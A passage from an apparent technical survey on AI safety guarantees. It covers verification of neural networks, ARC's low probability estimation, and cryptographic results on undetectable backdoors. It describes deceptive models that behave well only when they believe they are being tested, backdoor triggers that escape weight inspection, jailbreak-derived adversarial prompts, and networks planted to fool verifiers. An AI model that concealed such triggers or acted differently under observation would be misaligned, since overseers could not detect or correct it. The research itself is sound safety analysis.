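Current verifiers first calculate bounds that take little compute for the whole of X. If those don't settle the question, they split X, or separate a unit's on and off cases, and calculate new bounds for each part. A verifier may have to return "unknown" if it doesn't split, or may run out of time if it keeps splitting. This gets worse in deeper networks because loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this effect when they replaced CROWN's linear bounds with intervals in parts of some networks to save memory. The bounds changed by less than a ten-millionth in the shallowest network,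 by up to 5.6 in one twice as deep and by up to 792 in one three times as deep.

For image classifiers, X is usually a small region around one picture. A network is locally robust at a picture x₀ if every picture that differs from it by at most r in each pixel gets the same label as x₀. A proof of local robustness covers every input in the region, but a new picture will almost certainly lie outside every region that anyone has checked. Researchers often report the share of test pictures for which they have a proof. This share is an average over the test distribution, so it has the same limits as any other test score. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version of robustness, which covers all inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks.

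Verifiers have improved a lot since 2017, but the networks they can handle are still far smaller than a language model. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks that competitors had to analyse. The largest was an image classifier with 138 million weights, compared with 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network, though competitors didn't necessarily solve the problems they were set. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, as one set of problems had networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. Another set was devoted to vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, and its networks had at most 76,000 weights. The team that proposed this set kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are so difficult to verify. In 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed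 a proof for an image classifier from a set of problems whose networks have a few million weights.

Some engineers verify only a small part of a system. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides a robot's controller in two. A large model reads the camera images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small module with two layers of 32 units. This module also receives safety readings, such as distances to obstacles, and chooses the action. The researchers verify the small module for every list the large model could send, so the guarantee holds however badly the large model misreads a scene.

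Even this falls slightly short of a guarantee for every input. Corsi and colleagues use a verifier that relies partly on chance, and its certificate allows a small fraction of the approved region to be unsafe. To turn that fraction into a rate of violations, they must assume a limit on how concentrated the robot's time is in any one part of the region, which is an assumption about the deployment distribution. In their experiments, a separate safety program replaced unsafe actions outside the approved region, and they recorded no violations. The approach works because distances and positions are enough to define a collision, and there is no such definition for harmful text.

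### What changes with language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens, and each additional token multiplies that number by 100,000. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every possible prompt.

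However, a huge number of inputs isn't always a problem. Two cases covered all of the infinitely many points in the unit square. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues proved that a network which checks card numbers gives the right answer for all 10^16 strings of 16 digits. The proof took a tenth of a second because the calculation passes through only 145 distinct states. A language model had written the weights of this and 14 other small networks from plain-language descriptions, and the researchers certified 12 of the 15.

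They could do this because an ordinary program or mathematical rule could define the right answer for each task. They acknowledge that for a stand-alone rule, the program is simpler than the network. This matches Bollig's point about dogs, that people often don't need a network where ψ is easy to write. The certified networks also fail without warning outside their stated inputs. For example, one that finds shortest paths is exact for distances up to 4,096 but outputs 4,096 for anything longer.

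Agarwal and colleagues want to bring similar structure to language models by translating them into weighted automata. A weighted automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one token at a time, multiplies the weights along each path through its states, and adds up the results. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing such machines and checking their properties. Agarwal and colleagues propose rewriting a one-layer transformer as a network that reads tokens in order and keeps running totals. They would then tabulate that network's output on every string made of a beginning and an ending of up to n tokens each, and compress the table into an automaton.

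With 100,000 tokens and n = 2, the table would have about 10^20 entries. The researchers call this exponential growth a fundamental bottleneck and have not tried the method on real transformers. The construction also seems to have a gap, because the running totals depend on the last token before the network has read it. A working version would need a separate copy for each possible last token. For now, the proposal mostly explains why verifying a language model this way is difficult.

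*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gets further on a narrower problem. It takes one prompt and proves bounds on the probability that the model's response passes a fixed check. Its program builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose that, so far, finished responses that pass the check account for 60% of the probability and those that fail account for 15%. The remaining 25% belongs to unfinished responses, which could pass or fail, so the chance of passing is between 60% and 85%. The bounds are valid whenever the program stops, and they tighten as it continues.

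Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they borrow checks from existing benchmarks. A response fails the privacy check if it contains any of 3,294 email addresses from the company Enron, so a response that reveals only an address missing from the list would pass. A pattern-matching tool checks code for security flaws, and a classifier scores text for toxicity. The guarantee does not cover harms that these checks miss. It also covers only responses of at most 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other two tasks, and only one way of sampling the model's words.

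The researchers tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using 300 prompts for each task. They called a prompt risky if they could prove the response had more than a 10% chance of failing the check, and safe if they could prove the chance was at most 10%. For Llama-3.3-70B on toxicity, 279 prompts were risky, one was safe and 20 were undecided. With the same computing budget, a method that samples responses could prove only 34 of the prompts risky. For the smallest model on code, the program left 143 prompts undecided.

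These are proofs about large language models, but in each one X contains a single prompt. To cover more, Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random from a larger collection that combines ordinary requests with adversarial system prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy collection is risky for every model. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but the results support it only for privacy. The lowest figures for code and toxicity are 27% and 14%. Each percentage is an average over one distribution of prompts. The researchers suggest that anyone adopting a model recalculate it for the prompts they expect, which requires knowing what those are.

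A complete guarantee might be possible for a product that accepts only a short list of fixed prompts. The program checked 300 prompts in under 25 minutes on one or two graphics processors. At that rate, 10,000 would take about 14 hours, although the program might be unable to decide many of them. A product that lets users type freely has no fixed list to check.

### Proofs about the network that runs

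A proof can also fail because it describes a slightly different network from the one in use. Verifiers usually model exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step, so the order of the steps affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 1 rounds to 1000, so (1000 + 1) − 1000 gives 0, while (1000 − 1000) + 1 gives 1. The order in a real system can depend on the processor, the software and how many inputs the system handles at once.

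Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that differences in arithmetic between computing environments can invalidate a proof. They built networks that read handwritten digits with 98% accuracy in some environments and 0.1% in others, then tested them with eight verifiers, each of which missed at least some of the planted behaviour. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help unless the deployed network uses it too. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that rounding in their program meant its results were not strictly guaranteed.

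Szász and colleagues planted the behaviour deliberately, knowing where the network would run. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes outputs very little, and a proof with some margin would probably survive. The finding matters more to someone who gets a network from a supplier they don't trust. It also means a guarantee has to specify the computing environment as well as X and ψ.

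Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a partial solution. If all the numbers in a layer are whole-number multiples of one small unit, and their sums stay small enough, the computer never has to round, so the order of addition can't change the result. The weights of their small networks mostly meet this condition, but training rarely produces such weights. The argument also fails for the 16-bit arithmetic common in large models.

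### Searching for failures instead

When developers can't prove that a model has a property, they can search for counterexamples, which are inputs that make the model violate it. Szász and colleagues describe what such a search can establish in terms of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every property it approves is true, and complete if it approves every true property. A verifier that approves a property whenever its search finds no counterexample is complete, because a true property has none, but it isn't sound, because the search can miss a counterexample to a false property.

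The rules of the verification competition reflect this difference. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two programs disagree, the organisers side with the one reporting a failure only if it supplies an input that causes one, which they can check by running the network. One entrant, SobolBox, searched for failures by sampling. Its "no violation" answers are, in its own description, "high-confidence but unsound".

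Searches have already found prompts that break such a guarantee for general-purpose language models. Wadhwa and colleagues based their adversarial system prompts on published collections of jailbreaks, and many of these prompts had a proven chance of more than 10% of producing a response that failed the check. Any one of them refutes the claim that the model stays below 10% on every prompt. Developers can train a model to handle the prompts they know about, but they then have to search again, and finding nothing would still not prove the claim. Claims that a model is unable to do something dangerous have the same problem because they also cover every possible prompt.

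When skilled testers search for a failure and find none, the result is useful evidence, as Kaur's calculation showed, but it supports only a judgement of probability. Finding a failure doesn't show how often users will run into it. Estimating that frequency requires an average over inputs, which some researchers try to calculate from the model's weights instead of from samples.

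## Can failure rates be worked out from the weights?

Someone who wants the average of x² between 0 and 1 can square thousands of random numbers and take the mean, or can use calculus and get exactly 1/3. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes something like the second approach for AI models. Researchers at ARC, as the center is known, want to calculate how often a model fails by analysing its weights instead of running it on sampled inputs. They write the quantity they are after as

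P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x ∼ D

Here M is the model and D is the input distribution. C is a catastrophe detector, a program that takes the model's output and returns 1 if acting on it would cause large-scale harm. ARC calls the task low probability estimation because it is meant for failures too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. A mechanistic estimate is one that comes from analysing the network's workings.

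The weights don't determine the input distribution D or the output checker C. For C, ARC would start with a weaker but trusted model that has extra time to examine each output, although a cleverer model might fool it. Someone also has to choose D, and the resulting failure rate is an average over that distribution, as a test score is.

ARC is mainly worried about deceptive models, which behave well only while they think someone is testing them. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use. If that happened once in a trillion inputs, testers would never see it, but the model's failure rate would still be far higher than an honest model's, because an honest model wouldn't carry out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. An estimate of the failure rate therefore doesn't have to be very accurate to tell the two apart.

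This helps, because accurate estimates for every possible network are probably out of reach. Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete used puzzles made of clauses such as "A or B or C", and counting a puzzle's solutions is at least as hard as finding one. But a rough estimate is easy. Setting the variables to true or false at random satisfies a clause with three different variables 7 times in 8. If three such clauses are independent, the chance of satisfying all of them is (7/8)³, or about 67%. In ARC's example the clauses share variables, and the true figure is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%. In much of its work, ARC starts by assuming independence in this way and then looks for the structure that makes the assumption wrong.

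### Passing a distribution through the layers

A network computes its output layer by layer. Let x₀ be the input and x₁, x₂ and so on be the activations, the numbers output by the units in each layer. If x₀ is drawn from D, the activations in each later layer also have a distribution, but it is usually too complicated to write down. ARC's basic method replaces it with a simpler distribution of some chosen type, uses that to work out the next layer's distribution, and repeats. C can also be a network, so the last layer of the combined network outputs 0 or 1, and the estimate is the probability of a 1.

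The simplest useful choice is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with one dimension for each unit in the layer. The mean and variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair of units determine it completely. After each layer, the algorithm calculates these numbers and uses the Gaussian that matches them for the next step of the calculation. This is called moment matching.

The two-unit network from the discussion of proofs is small enough to analyze by hand. It computes a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and outputs a + b. Suppose that under D, the two inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

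1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 2.
2. ReLU turns the negative half of this into zeros, so a has mean 1/√π ≈ 0.56 and variance 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.68. So does b. The two are never positive together, and their covariance is −1/π ≈ −0.32.
3. The output a + b therefore has mean 2/√π ≈ 1.13 and variance 2 − 4/π ≈ 0.73.

Both final numbers are exactly right and were calculated without running the network. But an approximation can describe typical behaviour accurately and still be very inaccurate for rare events. Suppose C flags any output above 6. The Gaussian with this mean and variance gives that a probability of about 5.5 in a billion, while the true probability is about 2.2 in 100,000, or 4,000 times higher. The real output is |x₁ − x₂|, which is never negative and has a long upper tail, while the Gaussian is symmetrical and puts 9% of its probability below zero.

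### Features that occur together

ARC illustrates how internal structure could help with a detector that fires only if the model's output is too large in 20 directions at once. Suppose researchers find a feature for each direction, meaning a pattern of activity in the model that makes the output large in that direction, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

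(1/100)^20 = 10^−40

If instead they always occur together, the probability is 1%.

Even a weak correlation changes the answer enormously. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is a plan for a chemical plant, and that on these inputs each feature is active 90% of the time, independently of the others. On all other inputs each is active 0.91% of the time, which keeps the overall rate at 1%. The probability that all 20 are active is now at least

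0.001 × 0.9^20 ≈ 0.00012

or about 1 in 8,000. That is roughly 10^36 times the first answer, although the correlation between any two features is only about 0.08.

Features can be correlated because the model computes them from the same intermediate results, and an analysis of its weights could show this. They can also be correlated because inputs with one feature tend to have the others, as with the chemical plants.

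A layer-by-layer method can miss even the first kind. In another of ARC's examples, h is a complicated function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no visible pattern. The first layer of a network outputs both x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values agree, which they always do. The method can't track how h(x) depends on x because h is too complicated, so after the first layer it treats h(x) as a coin flip unrelated to x. At the second layer it treats the new h(x) as a separate coin flip. Two separate flips match half the time, so the method estimates 0.5 when the right answer is 1.

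ARC calls the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed for this reason and thinks an estimate has to consider all the layers together, but that creates another difficulty. If the approximate distribution includes combinations of activations that no input can produce, a network that checks its own work will appear to fail checks that it always passes. If the distribution includes only combinations that real inputs produce, it can't give failure a positive probability unless the network actually fails on one of those inputs, so someone would again have to search for a failing input. ARC tentatively proposes tracking summary numbers, such as means and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution has them.

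### A first comparison on language models

Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarises experiments from 2024 in which Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular target token. They drew prompts from eight distributions, each of which picked every token independently. One produced strings of hexadecimal digits, and another produced English words in random order. For each distribution, they chose 256 targets with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no failures. Wu and Hilton had measured the true probabilities with much larger samples.

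Two of the methods used importance sampling, which reweights results in the same way as the importance weighting used to apply test results to deployment. Here the researchers could choose the sampling distribution, so they picked one that made the target more likely. One method raised the probability of helpful tokens separately at each position. The other took a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that worked together.

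The other two methods, which ARC calls activation extrapolation, ran the model on ordinary inputs and used the results to estimate the probability of rare outputs. The simpler one recorded how far the target's score fell short of the top score, fitted a Gaussian to those gaps and used it to estimate the chance of the gap closing. The better one split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, so 10,000 samples yielded 100 million artificial ones. This assumes that the parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

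The two importance sampling methods performed best. The method that recombined activations came third, and the Gaussian method was barely better than giving the same well-chosen estimate every time.

ARC still saw more promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that fail. A model could, for example, output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code with no pattern that anyone can exploit. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate, at about 1 in 2^256. Wu and Hilton's experiments included no case this hard. The failures they studied were also easier to deal with than real ones, since a developer worried about one token could block it. In real prompts, unlike theirs, each word depends heavily on the others.

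### Matching the accuracy of sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since adopted a more exact target, the matching sampling principle, which its paper *Competing with sampling* describes. The average of N random samples of a model's output has an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the output. The principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well in about the time that N runs would take. The method may also use an explanation of the network's structure that is at most about as long as the weights. No human has to understand this explanation, but it can't just contain the answer, because the method has to answer many different questions about the same network.

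ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0. An algorithm then tries 100 of the 2^n possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n, because the 100 results are not yet a reason to change the estimate for the other inputs. Setting aside such a consistent pattern seems unreasonable for an ordinary program, but less so for a model that may be behaving well because it is being tested.

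The argument for the conjecture is that surprising averages have causes. Suppose a rough analysis of a circuit predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The circuit may use the same inputs in several places, and the explanation can include that. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The method can then check all the combinations one by one. This makes the conjecture plausible, but it doesn't show how to find the explanation for a large model.

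In the simplest networks, no explanation is necessary. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The weights were random, as they are before training starts, and each input number was an independent Gaussian under D. The paper extends moment matching by also tracking higher-order cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. The higher orders measure how a distribution differs from a Gaussian, including the kind of lopsidedness that made the tail estimate inaccurate for the two-unit network.

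Tracking cumulants up to order K makes the squared error shrink in proportion to 1/n^K as the network's width n grows. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a small enough target squared error ε², their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial units instead of ReLUs, and it guarantees an advantage only when the network is wide enough.

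Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested its algorithms on ReLU networks of realistic widths. With 4 hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms sometimes matched sampling's error with under 1/100 of the computation. With 2 hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With 8 hidden layers, tracking fourth-order cumulants gave worse results than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the new algorithms were often slower than sampling because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware.

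To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that a unit output 1 if its weighted sum was above 3 and 0 otherwise. They allowed about as much computation as 5,695 samples take. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The new algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true probability even at around 1 in 570,000, and it beat all the other methods they tried until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. This is a clear advance, because methods that work without finding failures had lost in the 2024 comparison, but the networks here were much simpler and D was equally artificial.

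Existing algorithms still break down as networks get deeper, as Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains, so ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have run a contest for better ones. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the second phase's networks wider and shallower to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

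### Trained networks, even tiny ones

None of this yet covers trained networks. The algorithm leaves out high-order cumulants because they are small when the weights are random, but training can make particular ones important. ARC hopes to give the algorithm advice about which ones to track and update that advice at every step of training. The finished weights alone may not be enough to work out which ones matter, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that you can learn nothing from its code that you couldn't learn by running it. ARC's method for trained networks would therefore probably need both the weights and a record of how training produced them.

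Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how far there is to go. It is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, and the family that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has 10 weights and a list of two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. From the weights, researchers worked out that it compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, and that near the line x₀ = x₁ the coefficients a₀ and a₁ differ by about 1 part in 2,048. On a graph of x₀ against x₁, the wrong answers fill two slivers, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Independent Gaussian inputs fall in every direction from the origin equally often, so the error rate is the slivers' share of the full circle:

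(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate, and it took a few operations instead of tens of thousands of samples. The rate also depends entirely on D. If the inputs were two thermometer readings from the same room, they would often fall inside the slivers, and the model would fail far more often with the same 10 weights.

ARC more or less understands a 32-weight model that reads three numbers, and its estimate of that model's accuracy is about as efficient as sampling. The next model it studied closely has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units compute. One of them keeps track of the largest number up to the step before last. They used the same idea to hand-build a 22-unit network that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained model's other 11 units have too many connections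 to analyse this way. ARC found no estimate of that model's accuracy that could compete with sampling, and would consider one a major research breakthrough.

The limit of 432 weights is far below the 13,000 in aircraft networks whose properties verifiers have proved, but those proofs took hours, and ARC's method is allowed only as much computation as sampling would need for the same accuracy. Sampling is hardest to beat when failures are common, because a few thousand quick runs are enough to measure a failure rate of 1 in 20 well. A method that does worse than sampling on common failures could still be valuable for failures that sampling never finds.

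A different approach is to prove a bound on average accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does this for small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list of K numbers. Running a model on every possible list gives its exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with K. The researchers therefore looked for shorter proofs based on how the weights do the task, and a better understanding of this gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small unexplained errors, because a proof has to assume the worst case for each one and they add up.

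These bounds are on average accuracy over the uniform distribution, in which every list of K numbers is equally likely. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried to estimate accuracy on the same task without a proof, but used only lists in which the numbers are all different. With K = 4 and 64 possible numbers, 9% of lists contain a repeat, so a model that failed on exactly those lists would be 91% accurate under the first distribution and 100% accurate under the second. A proof is more trustworthy than an estimate, but a proof that accuracy is at least 95% allows any failure rate up to 5%, so it can't rule out rare catastrophes.

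Nobody can work out a large language model's failure rate from its weights. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

### Correlations that aren't in the weights

Every result so far uses an input distribution D that can be written as a formula. A former ARC researcher argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that the method will struggle with real inputs even if the rest of it works. Suppose ARC's tools show that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But people who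 are extremely unkind may well be untruthful too, and if the properties always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000. The correlation depends on the people writing the prompts, so the weights might not contain it.

The two-unit network has the same problem. With independent inputs, its output exceeds 6 about 1 time in 45,000. The rate falls to about 5 in 10^41 if x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and rises to about 1 in 500 if the correlation is −0.9. No analysis of the weights could show which figure applies. The former researcher points out that the problem is worse for agents, because an estimate for a model that can search the web has to include what it will find there.

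The Alignment Research Center (ARC) agrees that this information has to come from outside the model. According to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the only way to learn how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice is to measure it. ARC would learn about the inputs from samples and use mechanistic analysis only for the model. It treats the two differently because training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimised the natural world to do so. In the simplest case, researchers know that the inputs follow a Gaussian with an unknown mean. They estimate the mean from a sample, then use it and the weights to calculate the model's average output. This is more accurate than averaging the model's outputs on the same sample.

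This is a sensible way to divide the work, and it makes good use of deployment records, since developers can collect far more inputs than they can judge responses to. But it moves the problem of rare events from the model to the inputs. If none of 10,000 prompts has all three properties, then by the rule of three they could still occur together in as many as 3 prompts out of 10,000. Getting from there to 8 in a trillion requires an assumption about combinations that nobody has seen. The argument about nature also doesn't apply to users who search for jailbreaks, because they do optimise their inputs to make the model fail. ARC has spent very little time on real data so far.

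Another of ARC's answers is to choose D without trying to match real use. ARC would treat a red team as a process that produces inputs at random, and estimate the probability that this process ever finds a catastrophic input, even if the team has found none. ARC also suggests adding random noise to the training inputs to spread D more widely. Developers could then train the model to minimize the estimated probability.

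This gives an exact meaning to a question that testers already care about, and it could improve training even if the numbers are only roughly right. It doesn't give a failure rate for deployment, but if no input is more than Γ times as likely in deployment as under D, the deployment failure rate is at most Γ times the rate under D. Three million tests without a failure can't bound the rate under D much below 1 in a million. If a mechanistic estimate could credibly put that rate at 1 in a trillion, the deployment rate would be at most 1 in a million even with a Γ of a million.

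It is hard to find a D that includes everything users might send without making Γ enormous. A uniform distribution over the 10^100 possible 20-token prompts gives each one a probability of 10^−100. If one prompt makes up a thousandth of real traffic, Γ is 10^97. An estimate low enough to compensate would depend almost entirely on assuming independence, and a correlation of 0.08 was enough to make such an assumption wrong by a factor of 10^36. A red team's process produces more realistic prompts, so using it as D could make Γ much smaller. But the former researcher doubts that anyone can describe a distribution in which every sample looks real and the model has a noticeable chance of misbehaving. There are also triggers that nobody can produce in advance, and a red team's D would give them almost no probability.

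ARC's last answer is that an estimate only has to reflect the inputs "as well as the AI system" does. If a deceptive model expects a certain input and plans to act on it, ARC wants its estimate to include whatever the model has learned about when that input will arrive. If the model has learned that untrue prompts tend to be unkind, the estimate should include that too, but it can leave out correlations the model hasn't learned.

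*Low Probability Estimation* argues that this standard is too low for accidental failures. A model has usually learned nothing about how often users will send prompts that trigger these failures, so an estimate could meet ARC's standard and be far from the true rate. An operator who wants to predict the number of failures next month still needs data on that month's inputs.

The standard makes more sense for deliberate failures, because a model waiting for an opportunity needs some way of recognising it and may have some expectation of how soon it will come. But the former researcher spent a year at ARC without finding a clear account of what it means for an estimate to include what a model "knows". If it means extracting a probability that the model uses in its own planning, passing distributions through layers seems the wrong tool, because the information is to be found on the one occasion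 when the model makes its plan. ARC had tried to extract such hidden knowledge before it took up low probability estimation, and hadn't solved the problem.

Christiano thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is about as easy as training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include explaining trained models automatically and separating what must be learned about the world from what can be worked out about the model.

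## Can inspecting the weights rule out hidden behaviour?

A tester who sees only a model's responses can miss a trigger that never comes up in testing. Access to the weights gives the tester much more to work with, but cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, no practical inspection of the weights can rule out a trigger that someone has hidden on purpose.

### What counts as undetectable

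*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have kept a secret key that shows how to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. Researchers call this a backdoor. The changed applications, called triggers, are so rare among ordinary ones that an accuracy test won't include any.

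Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h̃ a model with a backdoor. An inspector is any program A that examines a model and outputs 1 for "clean" or 0 for "altered". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every A that runs in polynomial time,

| P(A(h) = 1) − P(A(h̃) = 1) | is negligible

Polynomial time means A's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, which sets the size of the problem. Negligible means the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for inspectors who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for inspectors who have the architecture and all the weights.

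The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as most of cryptography already does. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result about the same backdoor, that an inspector with the weights may notice that someone has altered the model but still can't find a single input on which it differs from the original.

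The white-box theorems cover much less. One applies to networks with a single hidden layer of cosine units whose weights are random. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. These problems involve finding short distances between the points. The other theorem applies to similar networks of ReLU units and assumes that nobody can efficiently solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

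### What an approval is worth

Suppose an inspection program approves 99% of clean models. If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, the program also approves almost exactly 99% of the models that have it, so its approval leaves the odds that a model is clean essentially unchanged. By comparison, the failure of Kaur's hypothetical red team raised those odds ninefold.

This also limits certificates, such as one stating that no small change to an input reverses the model's answer. Every model with the backdoor violates this property, so a sound verifier, which never approves a false claim, must reject all of them. If the verifier runs in polynomial time, it can't distinguish these models from clean ones, so it must also reject nearly all the clean ones, even if they all have the property.

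The proofs about aircraft networks don't contradict this. Verifiers can take exponential time, but a network with 300 units may be small enough for them to finish. The theorems describe how the difficulty grows with network size, but they don't give a size at which inspection becomes impractical.

The bank could instead check the training. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computation ran as specified, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the procedure. It would also help only a client who knows which procedure to specify, and many clients hire an outside company because they lack that knowledge. The bank also can't count on further training to remove the backdoor, because for every network there is another of similar size that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent, the usual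 training method, never changes.

### Larger networks and stronger inspectors

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks of any depth, but only if the developer obfuscates every model (scrambles its code) before release. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or training data. The theorem assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of this scrambling, is possible. The version for language models also needs an assumption about hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical.

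In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) allowed the inspector unlimited computing power. They proved that the clean and altered models come from almost the same probability distribution, so the weights hold almost no evidence of the alteration. If the distance between the two distributions were 0.02, for example, an inspector who saw equal numbers of clean and altered models would guess right at most 51% of the time.

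The networks must have a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither enlarge nor shrink differences by more than a limited factor. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor is also unusual because it reveals pairs of very different inputs to which the model gives nearly the same output, but doesn't let its owner choose the model's output.

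An inspector with unlimited computing power could find such pairs by exhaustive search, but that would not expose the backdoor, because honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too. The only difference is that the owner of the altered network knows where some of them are. A "clean" network in this theorem is therefore one for which nobody has a key, and it may still have bad inputs.

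| Result | Networks covered | Inspector | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | Efficient, queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Efficient, has the weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Efficient, has the weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
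| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, if obfuscated before release | Efficient, has the weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet three conditions | Unlimited, has the weights | None for undetectability |

None of the white-box results covers a large language model as developers normally train and release one. The 2022 result for cosine networks is also weaker than it first appeared. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool those networks at least as well as inputs made with the key. An inspector could not tell whether anyone had tampered with such a network, but could still reject it because it is easy to fool.

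The lattice assumption came under scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, the kind the 2022 theorem relies on. Other findings in the same collection strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, so the assumption looks at least as safe as before.

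### A trigger that nobody can produce yet

Paul Christiano gives an example of hidden behaviour that needs no secret key. A hypothetical model behaves badly only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who has the primes can confirm them with one multiplication, but nobody is known to have found them.

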